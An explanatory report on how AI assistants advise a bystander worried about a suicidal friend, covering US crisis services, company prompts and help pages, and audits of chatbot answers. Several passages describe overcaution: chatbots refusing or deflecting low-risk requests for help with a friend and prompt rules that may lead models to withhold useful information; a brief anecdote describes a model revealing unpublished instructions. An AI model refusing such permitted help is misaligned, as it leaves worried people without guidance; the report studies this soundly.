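# AI advice to call the police in mental health crises and for welfare checks

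## The question a worried friend asks, and who can be sent

When someone in the United States fears that a friend or relative may attempt suicide, the usual public advice is to call an emergency number or a crisis line. People now also ask general-purpose AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini (assistants, for short) what to do, and a common answer is to call the emergency services. In much of the country that call brings armed police, sometimes ahead of an ambulance and sometimes instead of one. Whether calling is a good idea depends on facts that the person asking often does not know.

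This invented case is used throughout. Late one evening, a user tells an assistant that a friend who lives alone has texted that he cannot go on and has since stopped replying. The user asks what to do. The user is a bystander, meaning someone who is worried about another person, knows that person's state only at second hand, and has to decide what to do. The friend is the person in crisis, and he takes no part in the conversation. His text might announce a suicide attempt, or it might be about his divorce. He may have stopped replying because he is hurt, is asleep, or regrets sending the text.

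Three facts would do most to change the answer: whether he has already harmed himself, whether he has a weapon, and where he lives.

If he has harmed himself, he needs an ambulance from 911. The Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), the federal agency responsible for the 988 crisis line, sets a slightly lower threshold for calling 911. Its *988 Frequently Asked Questions* list an attempt in progress, and also a specific plan that the person is able to carry out and intends to carry out immediately. A friend or relative with a less urgent worry can call 988. The bystander in the example cannot tell whether the friend's situation meets the threshold for 911. Calling a neighbor who has a key, if there is one, might settle it in five minutes.

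A weapon makes the friend's case more urgent and limits who will come. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, lists access to lethal means as a factor that raises the risk that someone will act on suicidal thoughts. Human Rights Watch's *Self-Determination is the Pathway to Liberation* draws on a survey of more than 150 American crisis programs that work without police. Those programs may still bring officers when there is a weapon, and the New Orleans program takes only calls without weapons or violence. So a bystander who truthfully mentions a weapon will probably get the police, who will arrive expecting danger.

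Who can be sent also depends on where the friend lives. In San Diego County, a call to 988 can bring a clinician, a case manager and a peer specialist at any hour. Denver's team stops at 10 p.m., too early to respond to a text that arrives at eleven, and as of 2024 only 28 states had any crisis team working around the clock. In England, the police may treat the request as a matter for the health service under a 2023 government framework. *A Real and Immediate Risk* (Watson, 2024) traces that framework largely to the strain of mental health calls on police time. The 988 system routes calls by the caller's rough location or area code, so a bystander in another state may reach a counselor who knows nothing about the services in the friend's town.

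### Who can be sent

911 is the US number for emergencies that need someone there immediately, such as medical emergencies, fires and crimes in progress. The dispatcher can send police, firefighters or an ambulance. For a mental health crisis, dispatchers typically send police, according to Human Rights Watch. Ambulance crews often wait for officers to declare a scene safe before they go in, so a caller who asks only for an ambulance may get police too.

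Since July 2022, people have been able to reach the Suicide & Crisis Lifeline at 988 by call, text or chat. A counselor at one of more than 200 local centers answers, and will talk with a worried friend as readily as with the person in crisis. Most contacts end with that conversation. In a small share, the counselor sees an imminent risk to life that talking has not reduced, and contacts 911.

A crisis team (officially a "mobile crisis team") goes to the person without police. It usually has two members, often a mental health clinician and a peer, someone who has been through a mental health or drug crisis. Denver pairs a clinician with a paramedic or emergency medical technician. The team assesses the danger, tries to calm things down, and works with the person on a written safety plan that lists warning signs, ways of coping and people to call.

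A co-responder team pairs a police officer with a mental health worker. The clinician can assess the person and find services for him, but the officer often keeps the final say and the power to use force. SAMHSA lists such teams as one of the two main models of mobile crisis care, beside crisis teams proper. Human Rights Watch left them out of its survey of alternatives altogether, on the ground that an officer's presence can itself make a crisis worse. (It argues for responses without police, and says plainly that it did not measure how well any of the programs work.)

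A welfare check, or wellness check, is a visit, usually by police, that someone requests to find out whether another person is safe. The bystander in the example would request one by phoning the police to say that a friend has sent an alarming text and gone quiet. The friend may not expect the visit, and the officers at his door know little about him beyond what the bystander told the dispatcher.

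An involuntary hold is detention for psychiatric evaluation without the person's consent. *Decriminalizing Mental Illness Specialized Policing Responses* recounts that many states changed their laws to let police detain people with serious mental illness, at home or on the street, and take them to a treatment facility. According to SAMHSA, most people with suicidal thoughts need neither forced transport nor a hospital bed. But Saltz and Leibowicz report that some people avoid crisis lines and keep suicidal thoughts to themselves because they fear a hold. A friend who has had police come to his door may hesitate to text for help again.

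A bystander chooses which number to call, but other people decide who comes. *Decoupling Crisis Response from Policing* (Rafla-Yuan, Chhabra and Mensah, 2021) describes two cases in which police killed someone whose relative had called for help. In Philadelphia in October 2020, the mother of Walter Wallace Jr., a 27-year-old with bipolar disorder, called for an ambulance. Police got there first and shot him dead. In the San Diego area in 2016, Alfred Olango was distraught over a friend's suicide, and his sister asked for a psychiatric response team. None was available, and the officers who came instead killed him while he was holding a vaping device. The three writers are psychiatrists who chose these cases to argue for teams led by unarmed clinicians. Such deaths are not isolated. Human Rights Watch counts more than 20 people killed by police during mental health crises since 2015 in New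 York City alone, but a count of deaths can't show how likely the next call is to end in one. The two cases do show that a relative can explicitly ask for medical or psychiatric help and get armed police.

### How police became the default

Rafla-Yuan and colleagues write that before the late 1960s, American police officers and morticians answered most medical emergencies, carrying patients to the hospital in police cars or hearses with little or no equipment. In Pittsburgh, where a city ordinance gave police the job, Black community leaders, physicians and city officials set up the Freedom House Ambulance Service in 1967. Its crews, recruited from Black neighborhoods, were among the first to treat cardiac arrest in the field. Medicine later built its own emergency service along those lines, but psychiatry did not build one on anything like the same scale.

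The usual explanation is deinstitutionalization, the emptying of the big state mental hospitals, which held nearly 600,000 people at their peak in 1955. Adjusted for population, that is close to today's incarceration rate, according to the policing scholar David Thacher (2022) in *Ghosts of Deinstitutionalization*. According to *Police Reform From the Perspective of Mental Health Services and Professionals*, early psychiatric drugs, the Community Mental Health Act of 1963 and the civil rights movement helped to empty the hospitals, and hundreds of thousands of patients moved back into the community. Lamb, Weinberger and DeCuir (2002), in *The Police and Mental Health*, also write that with people who had severe mental illness now living outside hospitals, police became the professionals who dealt with them in a crisis and often decided whether they entered the mental health system. Two old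 legal principles supported this role: the power of the police to protect the community, and *parens patriae*, the state's duty to look after people whose disabilities leave them unable to protect themselves.

Thacher has since argued that this story starts too late, an argument the criminologist Justin Nix summarizes in *How Did Police Become America's Mental Health First Responders?* Early in the twentieth century, officers dealt with mental illness mostly by taking patients to the hospital after a judge had ordered them committed. This work was scheduled, and anyone who needed an officer in a hurry had to run into the street and shout. The telephone and the radio patrol car changed this in the 1930s and 1940s. Starting in the 1950s, when the state hospitals were at their fullest, studies describe frantic relatives and neighbors phoning the police about a crisis in a private home.

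The two accounts are compatible up to a point. Emptying the hospitals must have left many more people living where someone might call the police about them, and Thacher's dates show only that police were already doing this work. But the difference matters to anyone who wants to replace them. More treatment should relieve police of the work if they do it because the hospitals closed, but if they do it because they will come at once at any hour, a replacement has to do that too. The friend in the example sent his text late in the evening, when clinics are closed but a patrol car is nearby. For a long time, psychiatrists had little interest in responding this way. One health officer reported in 1962 that few of them had ever answered an emergency call in a home or on the street.

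Advocates hoped that 988 would change this. In a pre-launch factsheet, SAMHSA called the number a first step toward a transformed crisis system and compared it with the growth of ambulance services. Rafla-Yuan and colleagues saw it as a chance to make crisis response part of health care, with clinicians sent out and police kept in reserve. The National Alliance on Mental Illness (NAMI), an advocacy group, wrote in its *988 Toolkit for Nationwide Availability on July 16* (2022) that "everyone in a mental health crisis deserves a mental health response."

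A counselor on the national crisis line can talk to anyone in the country, but can send a crisis team only where one exists, and SAMHSA acknowledged in December 2025 that some areas still had none. The 911 system has the same gap. In a Pew Charitable Trusts survey of 911 call centers, most could send officers with crisis training to at least some calls, but fewer than half had a mobile crisis team in their area, even counting teams that included police.

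### Two neighboring questions

Most of the public argument about chatbots and suicide concerns users who are suicidal themselves, rather than users worried about a friend. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) gives an estimate, based on OpenAI's data, that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. Naomi Nix's *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (2026) reports on research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer the user to help. In these conversations the user is the person at risk, so an assistant can ask him directly whether he has a plan and keep him talking while he decides whether to call someone.

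None of that is possible with a bystander, and the assistant's role is closer to coaching. Crisis lines use a method called QPR (question, persuade, refer), in which members of the public learn to ask someone about suicide, persuade them to accept help and direct them to it. Saltz and Leibowicz relay a suggestion that chatbots might do this themselves. In the example, the bystander is already in a position to do it and wants to know how.

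The other related question is whether an AI system should contact the authorities on its own. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, out of respect for users' privacy. Saltz and Leibowicz, who quote this passage, knew of no AI company that made such referrals as of early 2026. OpenAI has since built a milder, optional feature, described in Business Standard's *OpenAI to alert 'Trusted Contact' if it detects potential self-harm risk*, that lets an adult user name one other adult in advance. If automated systems flag a conversation and a human reviewer agrees that the concern is serious, that adult gets a short alert with links to guidance but no transcript. The recipient is then a bystander with even less information than the user in the example, and may well ask an AI assistant what to do.

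When an assistant gives advice, a person still makes the decision. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* also describes how ChatGPT may encourage people in sensitive moments to contact emergency services, crisis lines, professionals or people they trust. These options are very different for a bystander, and the wrong choice can hurt the friend. Police may force a meeting on a frightened man who had only switched off his phone. Or a bystander who has heard too much about police shootings may hold back from calling 911 while the friend lies injured. The practical question is whether the assistants' advice on whom to call reflects what researchers know about who comes and what happens next.

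## What AI companies tell their assistants to say

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publish some of the instructions and help pages that shape what their assistants tell someone worried about a friend. Most of this material concerns users who are suicidal themselves. It mentions people worried about someone else only occasionally, often in a single line. Otherwise, rules written for suicidal users shape the answers these people get.

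### How the answer and the banner reach the screen

In Claude, one system writes the answer and another decides whether to show a banner with crisis lines.

An assistant's advice depends first on its training. In a post on users' wellbeing, Anthropic describes using reinforcement learning to reward the model for appropriate answers about suicide and self-harm. The company decides what is appropriate from people's feedback and its own ideas about Claude's character, with advice from in-house experts. It sets out those ideas in *Claude's Constitution*, a long document that it also uses in training, where Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgment to fixed rules. They give the example of teaching Claude always to recommend professional help when an emotional topic comes up, even where this doesn't serve the person. Claude might then conclude that it cares more about covering itself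 than about the person it is talking to. Always telling a worried friend to call 911 would be a similar rule.

The model also receives a system prompt, a set of written instructions that comes before the user's first message. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes only one version, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. It uses other, unpublished versions when web search is turned on. A good answer to a bystander often requires a search, for example to find out whether a friend's county has a crisis team working at eleven at night, so the published prompt may not be the one in use in those chats.

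The programmer Simon Willison ran into the same limit. Willison (2026) recounts in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that Claude Fable 5.1's replies to him included detailed rules for ending a conversation that were not in its published prompt. According to those replies, the apps also add blocks of instructions depending on which features are on. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but this one fits what Anthropic writes about unpublished versions.

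The banner comes from a classifier, a small AI model that scans the conversation for signs that crisis resources might help. Claude doesn't control the banner, so its answer might suggest phoning a neighbor while the banner beside it offers a crisis line. Once the banner has appeared, it doesn't appear again for about two hours. Its list of helplines comes from ThroughLine, which maintains a directory of verified crisis services in more than 170 countries. OpenAI uses ThroughLine too, for the local helplines in ChatGPT and for help writing its page about them.

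Both companies choose helplines by the user's location. This works for a user who is in crisis, but it can produce the wrong helpline for a user worried about someone elsewhere. Someone in London who is worried about a friend in Ohio would presumably see the Samaritans, a British helpline, when a number that can reach services in Ohio would be more useful.

ChatGPT shows a similar message, headed "Help is available," when OpenAI's systems detect content that may relate to distress. OpenAI has also trained the model to connect warning signs scattered through a conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a separate model that can now write short factual notes, called safety summaries, that carry such signs from one conversation to the next for a limited time. OpenAI built this for users who may harm themselves or others. But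 a bystander who asks about the same suicidal friend on three evenings also mentions suicide repeatedly, and a useful note would have to make clear who was at risk. OpenAI's evaluators rated the notes 4.34 out of 5 on average for factual accuracy, but didn't report a separate figure for this case.

### Anthropic's instructions to Claude

The instruction most relevant to the police is at the end of the wellbeing section in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated 1 September. Anthropic tells Claude not to make categorical claims about confidentiality or the involvement of authorities when it directs someone to a crisis helpline. Anthropic's reason is that such assurances are inaccurate and vary by circumstance. (The page has a German title, but the prompt is in English.)

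If the bystander asks whether calling 988 will bring the police to the friend's door, under this rule Claude can't promise that it won't or claim that it always will. Claude can still say, accurately, that police are sent in a small share of contacts. However, under the same passage, Claude should offer resources "without making assurances about specific policies or procedures," and a cautious model could therefore leave out the police altogether. The rule also covers only helplines and includes no guidance on describing a 911 call, which is far more likely to bring officers.

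The Fable 5.1 prompt also covers people who describe a harmful experience with crisis services or mental health care. Anthropic wants Claude to acknowledge the experience in proportion, without making sweeping claims about the whole system or agreeing that avoiding future help is the rational conclusion. On this view, Claude can accept that one encounter went badly but shouldn't predict that every later one will.

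A bystander might well mention such an experience, for instance that officers handcuffed the friend the last time someone called. Anthropic's paragraph fits this situation only loosely, because the bystander may want help very much, but without officers. Claude can follow the rule and still explain how to ask for a crisis team. But the wording treats "help" as a single thing that a person either accepts or avoids, so a model that follows it closely could mistake a preference for clinicians over police for a refusal of help.

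Prompts with later dates keep the rule about authorities but lack the paragraph about bad experiences. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) both include a version dated 9 November, which also mentions a newer Fable 5.2. The Opus 4.7 prompt has the rule in the same words as Fable 5.1's. In the Opus 5 prompt, Anthropic describes the assurances only as variable, not as inaccurate, and leaves out the sentence about policies and procedures. These differences are not a retraction, because each model has its own prompt, but they mean that a bystander who mentions the handcuffs may get a different kind of answer depending on which Claude model is selected.

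The two November prompts also contain an instruction that the Fable 5.1 prompt lacks, and it matters more for a bystander. If Claude suspects that "the person" may be in a mental health crisis, it should avoid asking safety assessment questions, though it can express concern and offer resources. "The person" seems to mean the user, and there is a case for leaving such questions to trained counselors when the user is at risk. But when the user is a bystander worried about a friend, the choice between calling 911 and 988 depends on whether the friend has hurt himself, whether he has a plan, and whether there is a weapon. Read literally, the instruction doesn't apply to a bystander, but a model that has learned to avoid such questions whenever suicide comes up may avoid them here too.

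Anthropic also wants Claude to ask at most one question per response and to try to answer an unclear query before asking for details. So even a model willing to ask about the friend's condition would probably give advice before asking. That advice could be conditional, such as calling 911 if the friend is hurt and 988 if there is no sign of injury.

More general rules also affect the answer. In its prompt for Fable 5.1, Anthropic tells the model to keep its replies short and its caveats brief. The model could easily treat a sentence about who may turn up at the door as a caveat and leave it out. In the same prompt, Anthropic tells Claude that if someone mentions emotional distress, it should withhold information that could be used for self-harm and address the distress instead. Claude could apply this rule to a frightened bystander who asks whether something a friend has done is medically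 dangerous, and a reply about feelings would waste that person's time.

Claude should avoid claims about any individual's mental state, since it knows only what the user has typed and can't verify it. This general rule helps the bystander because it should keep Claude from saying, based on one text message, that the friend is suicidal or probably fine.

The three prompts contain no instructions for answering a user who asks about another person's crisis, and no emergency number. When Claude tells a bystander to call 911, it must be drawing on its training or on instructions that Anthropic doesn't publish.

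### Whether the banner appears for a bystander

Anthropic does consider bystanders in its protocol for suicide and self-harm, a short public document separate from the prompts. Anthropic writes there that its detection systems look for users expressing suicidal thoughts and for other moments when support resources may help, "including when a user seeks guidance on helping a third party in distress," as the bystander in the example does.

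The next part of the protocol, on what happens after detection, is narrower. The banner appears when a user may be expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm, or is engaging with fiction or other media centered on those themes. This part doesn't mention users who ask about someone else. The omission may be careless drafting, or Anthropic may detect such questions and show nothing. The company's other descriptions don't make clear which. In the wellbeing post, Anthropic gives suicidal ideation and fictional scenarios as examples of what the classifier flags. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, a help page for users, describes the trigger more broadly. The banner may appear whenever a conversation touches on topics related to distress, suicidal thoughts or self-harm, as a bystander's question certainly would. On the same page, Anthropic writes that it would rather offer support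 where no one needs it than miss someone who does.

If the banner appears in the United States, it leads to 988 and Crisis Text Line, and either is a sensible place for the bystander to start. The banner may also offer a digital safety plan from Koko, a nonprofit that builds mental health tools. The plan takes about five minutes to make and could help the friend on a calmer day, but it gives the bystander little to act on tonight.

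The help page answers the bystander's question about 988 by saying that people can contact a helpline about someone else and that the counselor can advise them on how to approach that person. For medical emergencies, active injuries and immediate physical danger, Anthropic directs readers to 911, to 112 in much of Europe, or to an emergency room. The page says a helpline generally won't contact anyone else unless the counselor believes there is an immediate and serious safety risk, and even then the counselor will typically try to work with the caller first. It doesn't say whom the counselor would contact. This answer is also written for callers who are themselves at risk, whereas a bystander who calls about a friend can cooperate fully with the counselor without the friend knowing.

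OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* is similar, unsurprisingly, since ThroughLine helped write both pages. It also tells readers that they can contact a helpline about someone else, and it sends anyone who needs immediate medical attention to 911 or an emergency room. It is a little more explicit about confidentiality, and at least lets readers know that a call to a helpline can bring emergency responders to their home. It says that in rare cases of clear and immediate danger, the counselor will try to work with the caller "before involving emergency services."

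### OpenAI's advice to a bystander

Of the two companies, OpenAI gives bystanders the fullest advice, on a page for Trusted Contacts, the adults who may get an alert about a ChatGPT user. OpenAI aims to have a human review each case in under an hour, and ChatGPT warns the user beforehand that the contact may be alerted. The contact therefore learns of the danger some time after the conversation that prompted the alert, and the user may be expecting a call.

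OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* first advises the contact to find a private moment, listen without rushing to solve the problem, and ask plainly about suicide if worried. OpenAI cites research showing that asking does not increase suicidal thoughts or behavior. It suggests follow-up questions about urgency, such as whether the person is thinking of doing something today or soon, and warns against using guilt or playing down the problem. The contact can then offer to call or text a crisis line with the person. In its November prompts, Anthropic tells Claude to avoid such safety questions, although OpenAI's advice is for one person asking another.

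If the person can't be reached, OpenAI suggests that the contact try another way to get in touch, then ask another trusted person who may be able to check. In the example, that could be the neighbor with the key. If the contact believes the person may be in immediate danger, OpenAI advises contacting local emergency services right away.

That order makes sense because it puts the quick and harmless steps first. It also leaves the reader with the hardest judgment, which is whether the danger is immediate. A bystander with one alarming text and an unanswered phone doesn't know that, and the suggested questions don't help if the person isn't replying. OpenAI adds that a helpline can help a worried contact think through the next steps, which is probably the most useful advice on the page for this situation.

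OpenAI also sets a lower bar for calling emergency services than the federal government does. It tells the contact to call them if the person may be in immediate danger, has a plan for self-harm or cannot stay safe, or if the contact feels unsafe. A plan is enough by itself, whereas SAMHSA also looks for the ability and intention to carry it out immediately. If a friend says on the phone that he has a plan but does not intend to act on it tonight and is willing to keep talking, a bystander following SAMHSA's guidance would call 988, while one following OpenAI's would call emergency services.

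OpenAI's page is also not fully consistent about whether a helpline can replace emergency services. For a person who doesn't want to talk and may be in immediate danger, it recommends emergency services "or a helpline." In the passages on immediate safety and on someone who can't be reached, it recommends emergency services and either treats the helpline as extra support or leaves it out.

OpenAI addresses all of this advice to people and doesn't say whether ChatGPT would give a bystander the same advice. It says only that ChatGPT will suggest outside help "when appropriate."

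### What the law requires

Legislators have mostly written rules for suicidal users. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to maintain a protocol for preventing the chatbots from producing suicide or self-harm content. When a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the operator must show a notice referring them to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline or crisis text line. Operators must also publish the protocol on their websites and, from July 2027, report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many of these notices they issued.

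The statute defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, so lawyers can argue over how far it covers a general assistant. As worded, the duty to show a notice doesn't apply when a bystander reports a friend's suicidal thoughts but expresses none of their own. Anthropic goes further than this requirement by counting a bystander's questions among the moments its systems look for. The annual report won't show much about bystanders either, because it counts referrals, which don't show whether a worried friend called the right number.

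### Police, ambulances and the consequences of a call

The companies' documents differ in how much they offer a bystander and how much they disclose about what a call can lead to.

| Document | A user worried about someone else | Whom to call in an emergency | What may follow a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, prompt for Fable 5.1 | No specific instruction | No number given | No categorical claims about confidentiality or authorities |
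| Anthropic, prompt for Opus 5 | No specific instruction | No number given | The same rule, in slightly different words |
| Anthropic, suicide and self-harm protocol | Included in detection, missing from the description of the banner | 988 and Crisis Text Line, as crisis support | Support from trained people by phone, text or chat |
| Anthropic, helpline page | May contact a helpline for advice | 911, 112 or an emergency room | The helpline may contact someone if the risk is immediate and serious |
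| OpenAI, helpline page | May contact a helpline | 911 or an emergency room for medical care | The helpline may involve emergency services if danger is clear and immediate |
| OpenAI, Trusted Contact page | The whole page is for this reader | Local emergency services | Not described |

The advice in these documents never names police or mentions a crisis team that could come without them. It only implies ambulances, by telling people with injuries to call 911. The closest reference to police is the word "authorities" in Anthropic's prompts, which few bystanders will ever read. The help pages explain when to call emergency services and that a helpline may sometimes involve them, but not that the people who come will often be police.

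## What assistants answer when tested

The companies' published advice doesn't show what their assistants tell a bystander in practice. Researchers have tested assistants' answers about suicide many times since 2023, usually through audits, in which they put fixed questions to an assistant, often repeatedly, and code each answer by a stated scheme. They do not seem to have published an audit in which they ask as a bystander and record separately whether the assistant recommends the police, an ambulance, 988 or a crisis team. So nobody knows how often assistants advise people to send police to a friend's door, and no figure from the audits below can substitute for that rate.

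The audits show that assistants now almost always point a suicidal user toward some kind of help. They provide much less evidence about whether that help matches the level of danger, and very little about how assistants answer someone worried about a friend.

### Thirty questions about suicide

Two later teams have reused the questions from an audit that Ryan McBain of RAND, a nonprofit research organization, published with ten colleagues in 2025. According to *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* (Petrova, 2025), the researchers wrote 30 questions, ranging from requests for statistics to requests for instructions, and asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times. Thirteen psychiatrists and psychologists rated each question by the risk that someone could use a direct answer to harm themselves. Two of the researchers then marked each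 of the 9,000 answers as direct if it gave specific information related to the question, or nondirect if it refused, deflected or generalized. For nondirect answers, they also noted whether the assistant suggested seeking help or gave a hotline number.

All three models, which dated from late 2024, refused every question that the clinicians had rated very high risk. ChatGPT and Claude answered all the very-low-risk questions directly, while Gemini did so only 25 percent of the time. On high-risk questions, ChatGPT gave direct answers 78 percent of the time, Claude 69 percent and Gemini 20 percent. HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* adds that the odds of a direct answer were statistically no different for low-, medium- and high-risk questions than for very-low-risk ones.

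Live Science's *'Extremely alarming': ChatGPT and Gemini respond to high-risk questions about suicide* lists seeking advice for a friend with suicidal thoughts among the low-risk questions in the set. That rating makes sense because the clinicians' scale covers only the harm that a suicidal reader could do with the answer, and such advice is hard to misuse. If an assistant told the bystander in the example to send the police, and they woke a man who had simply gone to bed, the researchers would still have recorded a direct answer to a low-risk question, which is what they hoped to see.

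Petrova gives no separate figure for the friend question, but the results for similar questions were poor, at least for ChatGPT. 404 Media's *ChatGPT answered high risk questions about suicide, new study finds* quotes one, which asks for the best online resources for "someone who has been having suicidal thoughts." McBain and his colleagues found ChatGPT "averse" to answering such questions directly, even when the risk was low. When the chatbots declined, they typically encouraged the user to talk to a friend or a professional, or to call a hotline. The advice to talk to a friend is not much use to a user who is asking how to help one. ChatGPT also consistently gave an outdated hotline number.

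Newer models answer more directly. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, put the same 30 questions to GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and on low-risk questions they gave direct answers between 89 and 93 percent of the time on average. So a bystander who asks ChatGPT about a friend will now probably get a direct answer. Most of the team work for Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot called Ash, and they present Ash's lower rate of direct answers as a sign of safety. That is reasonable for the dangerous questions, but Ash answered the low-risk ones directly only 27 percent of the time, and a bystander gains nothing from an assistant that won't discuss how to help.

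The answer also depends on how the question reaches the model. Most audits use an application programming interface (API), which lets software developers send text to a model without using the company's own app. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two routes in March 2026. The researchers asked GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Scout each of McBain's questions 100 times by each route, for a total of 30,000 answers. The models gave direct answers 77 percent of the time through the API and 62 percent through the public websites. The gap was widest for high-risk questions, which got direct answers 80 percent of the time through the API and 48 percent through the websites. The companies evidently add safeguards to their consumer products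 that an API test misses. A bystander at home would normally use the consumer version, so an API audit may not show what that person would read.

Sample answers published by Cantor and colleagues show how little the label "direct" reveals about a reply. One of their questions is what to recommend for someone having suicidal thoughts, which is close to what a bystander would ask. The sample direct answer lists 988 and Crisis Text Line. The sample nondirect answer contains an apology, gives no advice, and refers the user to an international suicide prevention association. Both send the user elsewhere and differ only in how specific they are. By the same logic, a reply that said only "call 911" would presumably count as direct, and so would one that explained how to ask a friend about suicide, when to call an ambulance, and how to find a crisis team.

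### An audit that asked about a friend

In *An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires*, Campbell, Babb and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing the bystander's situation. They opened each conversation by telling the chatbot that they had a friend who was suicidal and had attempted suicide before. They then asked how to get help for the friend and which signs would show that the friend was serious. In March 2023 they tested ChatGPT 3.5, Bing Chat and Google's Bard. In the summer of 2024 they repeated the test on a larger group of chatbots that included Claude 2 and Google's Gemini, and added questions about what to do next and what to say to the friend.

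In 2023, all three chatbots gave a suicide hotline number, but only Bing Chat gave 988, which had been running for eight months. Only Bing Chat suggested further resources. None addressed lethality, which would presumably include a question about a weapon. The 2024 answers included more about warning signs, resources and ways to support the friend, and emphasized 988 more.

This study is useful evidence that assistants improved over that year, but it is small, and the companies have long since replaced the models it tested. Two trained school counselors coded the answers for empathy, tone and further resources, and for 2023 they also reported hotline numbers and lethality. They didn't report whether a chatbot recommended 911, the police or an ambulance, so even this study doesn't show who would have come if a bystander had followed the advice.

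Campbell and colleagues asked about a friend because they were interested in teenagers, who often describe their own suicidal thoughts as a friend's to avoid judgment and to see how others react. The "friend" in their script might therefore be the person asking, and an assistant can't tell from the words alone. If it replies that the friend's address should go to the police, a teenager who was really asking about himself may decide not to tell anyone else. A reply that begins with how to talk to the friend and what a crisis line can do would suit both a bystander and a person in crisis, except when there are signs that someone is already hurt.

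### Conversations with suicidal users

Nearly all the larger and more recent audits simulate a suicidal user. For *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025) collected 2,046 messages from public datasets of mental health conversations and sent each one three times to each of five models, including GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 nano and Llama 4 Scout. The messages cover six kinds of crisis, including suicidal thoughts, self-harm and panic. Another AI model, which the team had checked against human experts, rated each answer from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek V3.2 gave very few harmful answers, while GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout and Grok 4 Fast gave markedly more.

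All five models handled indirect or ambiguous signs of risk poorly, relied on formulaic replies, and often misread the user's situation. Those weaknesses would matter a great deal for a bystander, whose evidence is usually as indirect as the friend's text in the example. But the audit doesn't test messages from bystanders. Its definition of suicidal ideation starts from a user who expresses thoughts of wanting to die, so a message about someone else's thoughts doesn't clearly fit.

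*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) came closer to real use by testing public apps in long conversations. Most of the team work for Singapore's media and technology regulator. They had an AI model play six characters, from a teenager to an elderly person, each at two stages, thinking about suicide and planning it. They ran 960 conversations of 20 turns each, and a second model marked each chatbot turn for nine harmful behaviors and seven protective ones. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 1.4 harmful marks per conversation and GPT-5.5 averaged 2.1, while Grok 4.3 and the companion apps, Character.AI and Replika, averaged 12 or more. The leading assistants are therefore much safer for a suicidal user than some alternatives. The study didn't test how any of them responds to a worried relative of that user.

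Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on referrals in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*. In September 2026 they ran 2,550 scripted conversations through the API with 17 chatbots from eight companies. Two clinical psychologists on the team adapted the opening lines from a standard scale of suicide risk. The lines ranged from a passive wish to be dead to an announcement of an attempt that day. Whenever a chatbot recommended outside help, the simulated user turned it down, up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

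The chatbot recommended outside help in its first reply in 99.7 percent of the conversations, and it almost always named a specific resource, such as a crisis line. The researchers counted any recommendation to contact a person or service, or to be near someone, as a referral. By that measure, a vague wish to be dead and a stated plan to die today got the same result. The measure can't show whether the chatbots reserved 911 for the more serious statements.

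The chatbots differed much more after the user's first refusal. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending outside help through an average of 9.94 refusals out of ten, while Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped after one. In all five pairs of consecutive model versions tested, the newer version stopped sooner. A more serious opening line made only a small difference, with chatbots continuing to recommend help through about 1.3 more refusals on average.

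A bystander may also turn down the first suggestion. The scripted user kept saying that he would rather talk to the chatbot, but a bystander is more likely to say that he doesn't want to call the police on his friend. An assistant that then stops suggesting help leaves him without an ambulance when the friend may be injured, and one that keeps repeating "call 911" ignores a sensible objection when the friend is safe but frightened of officers. The obvious response is to ask what the bystander is afraid of, but Nepal and colleagues found that only 2 percent of 8,818 chatbot replies urging suicidal users to seek outside help asked what was getting in the way.

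Claude Opus 5 asked about the user's safety in 91 percent of its replies after a refusal, but the team tested it without a system prompt. Claude may ask far fewer such questions in Anthropic's own app, where the published prompt for Opus 5 discourages them.

### Older tests of judgment

Before these audits, researchers often tested what assistants knew about good responses rather than what they said to users. One such test used the Suicide Intervention Response Inventory (SIRI-2), a questionnaire with 24 invented scenarios and 48 possible replies to a suicidal person. The test-taker rates how appropriate each reply is, and the score measures how far those ratings are from experts' ratings, so a lower score is better. The systematic review *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 36.7, better than trained mental health professionals,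 ChatGPT-4o scored 45.7, about the level of counselors with a master's degree, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 54.5, about the level of untrained school staff.

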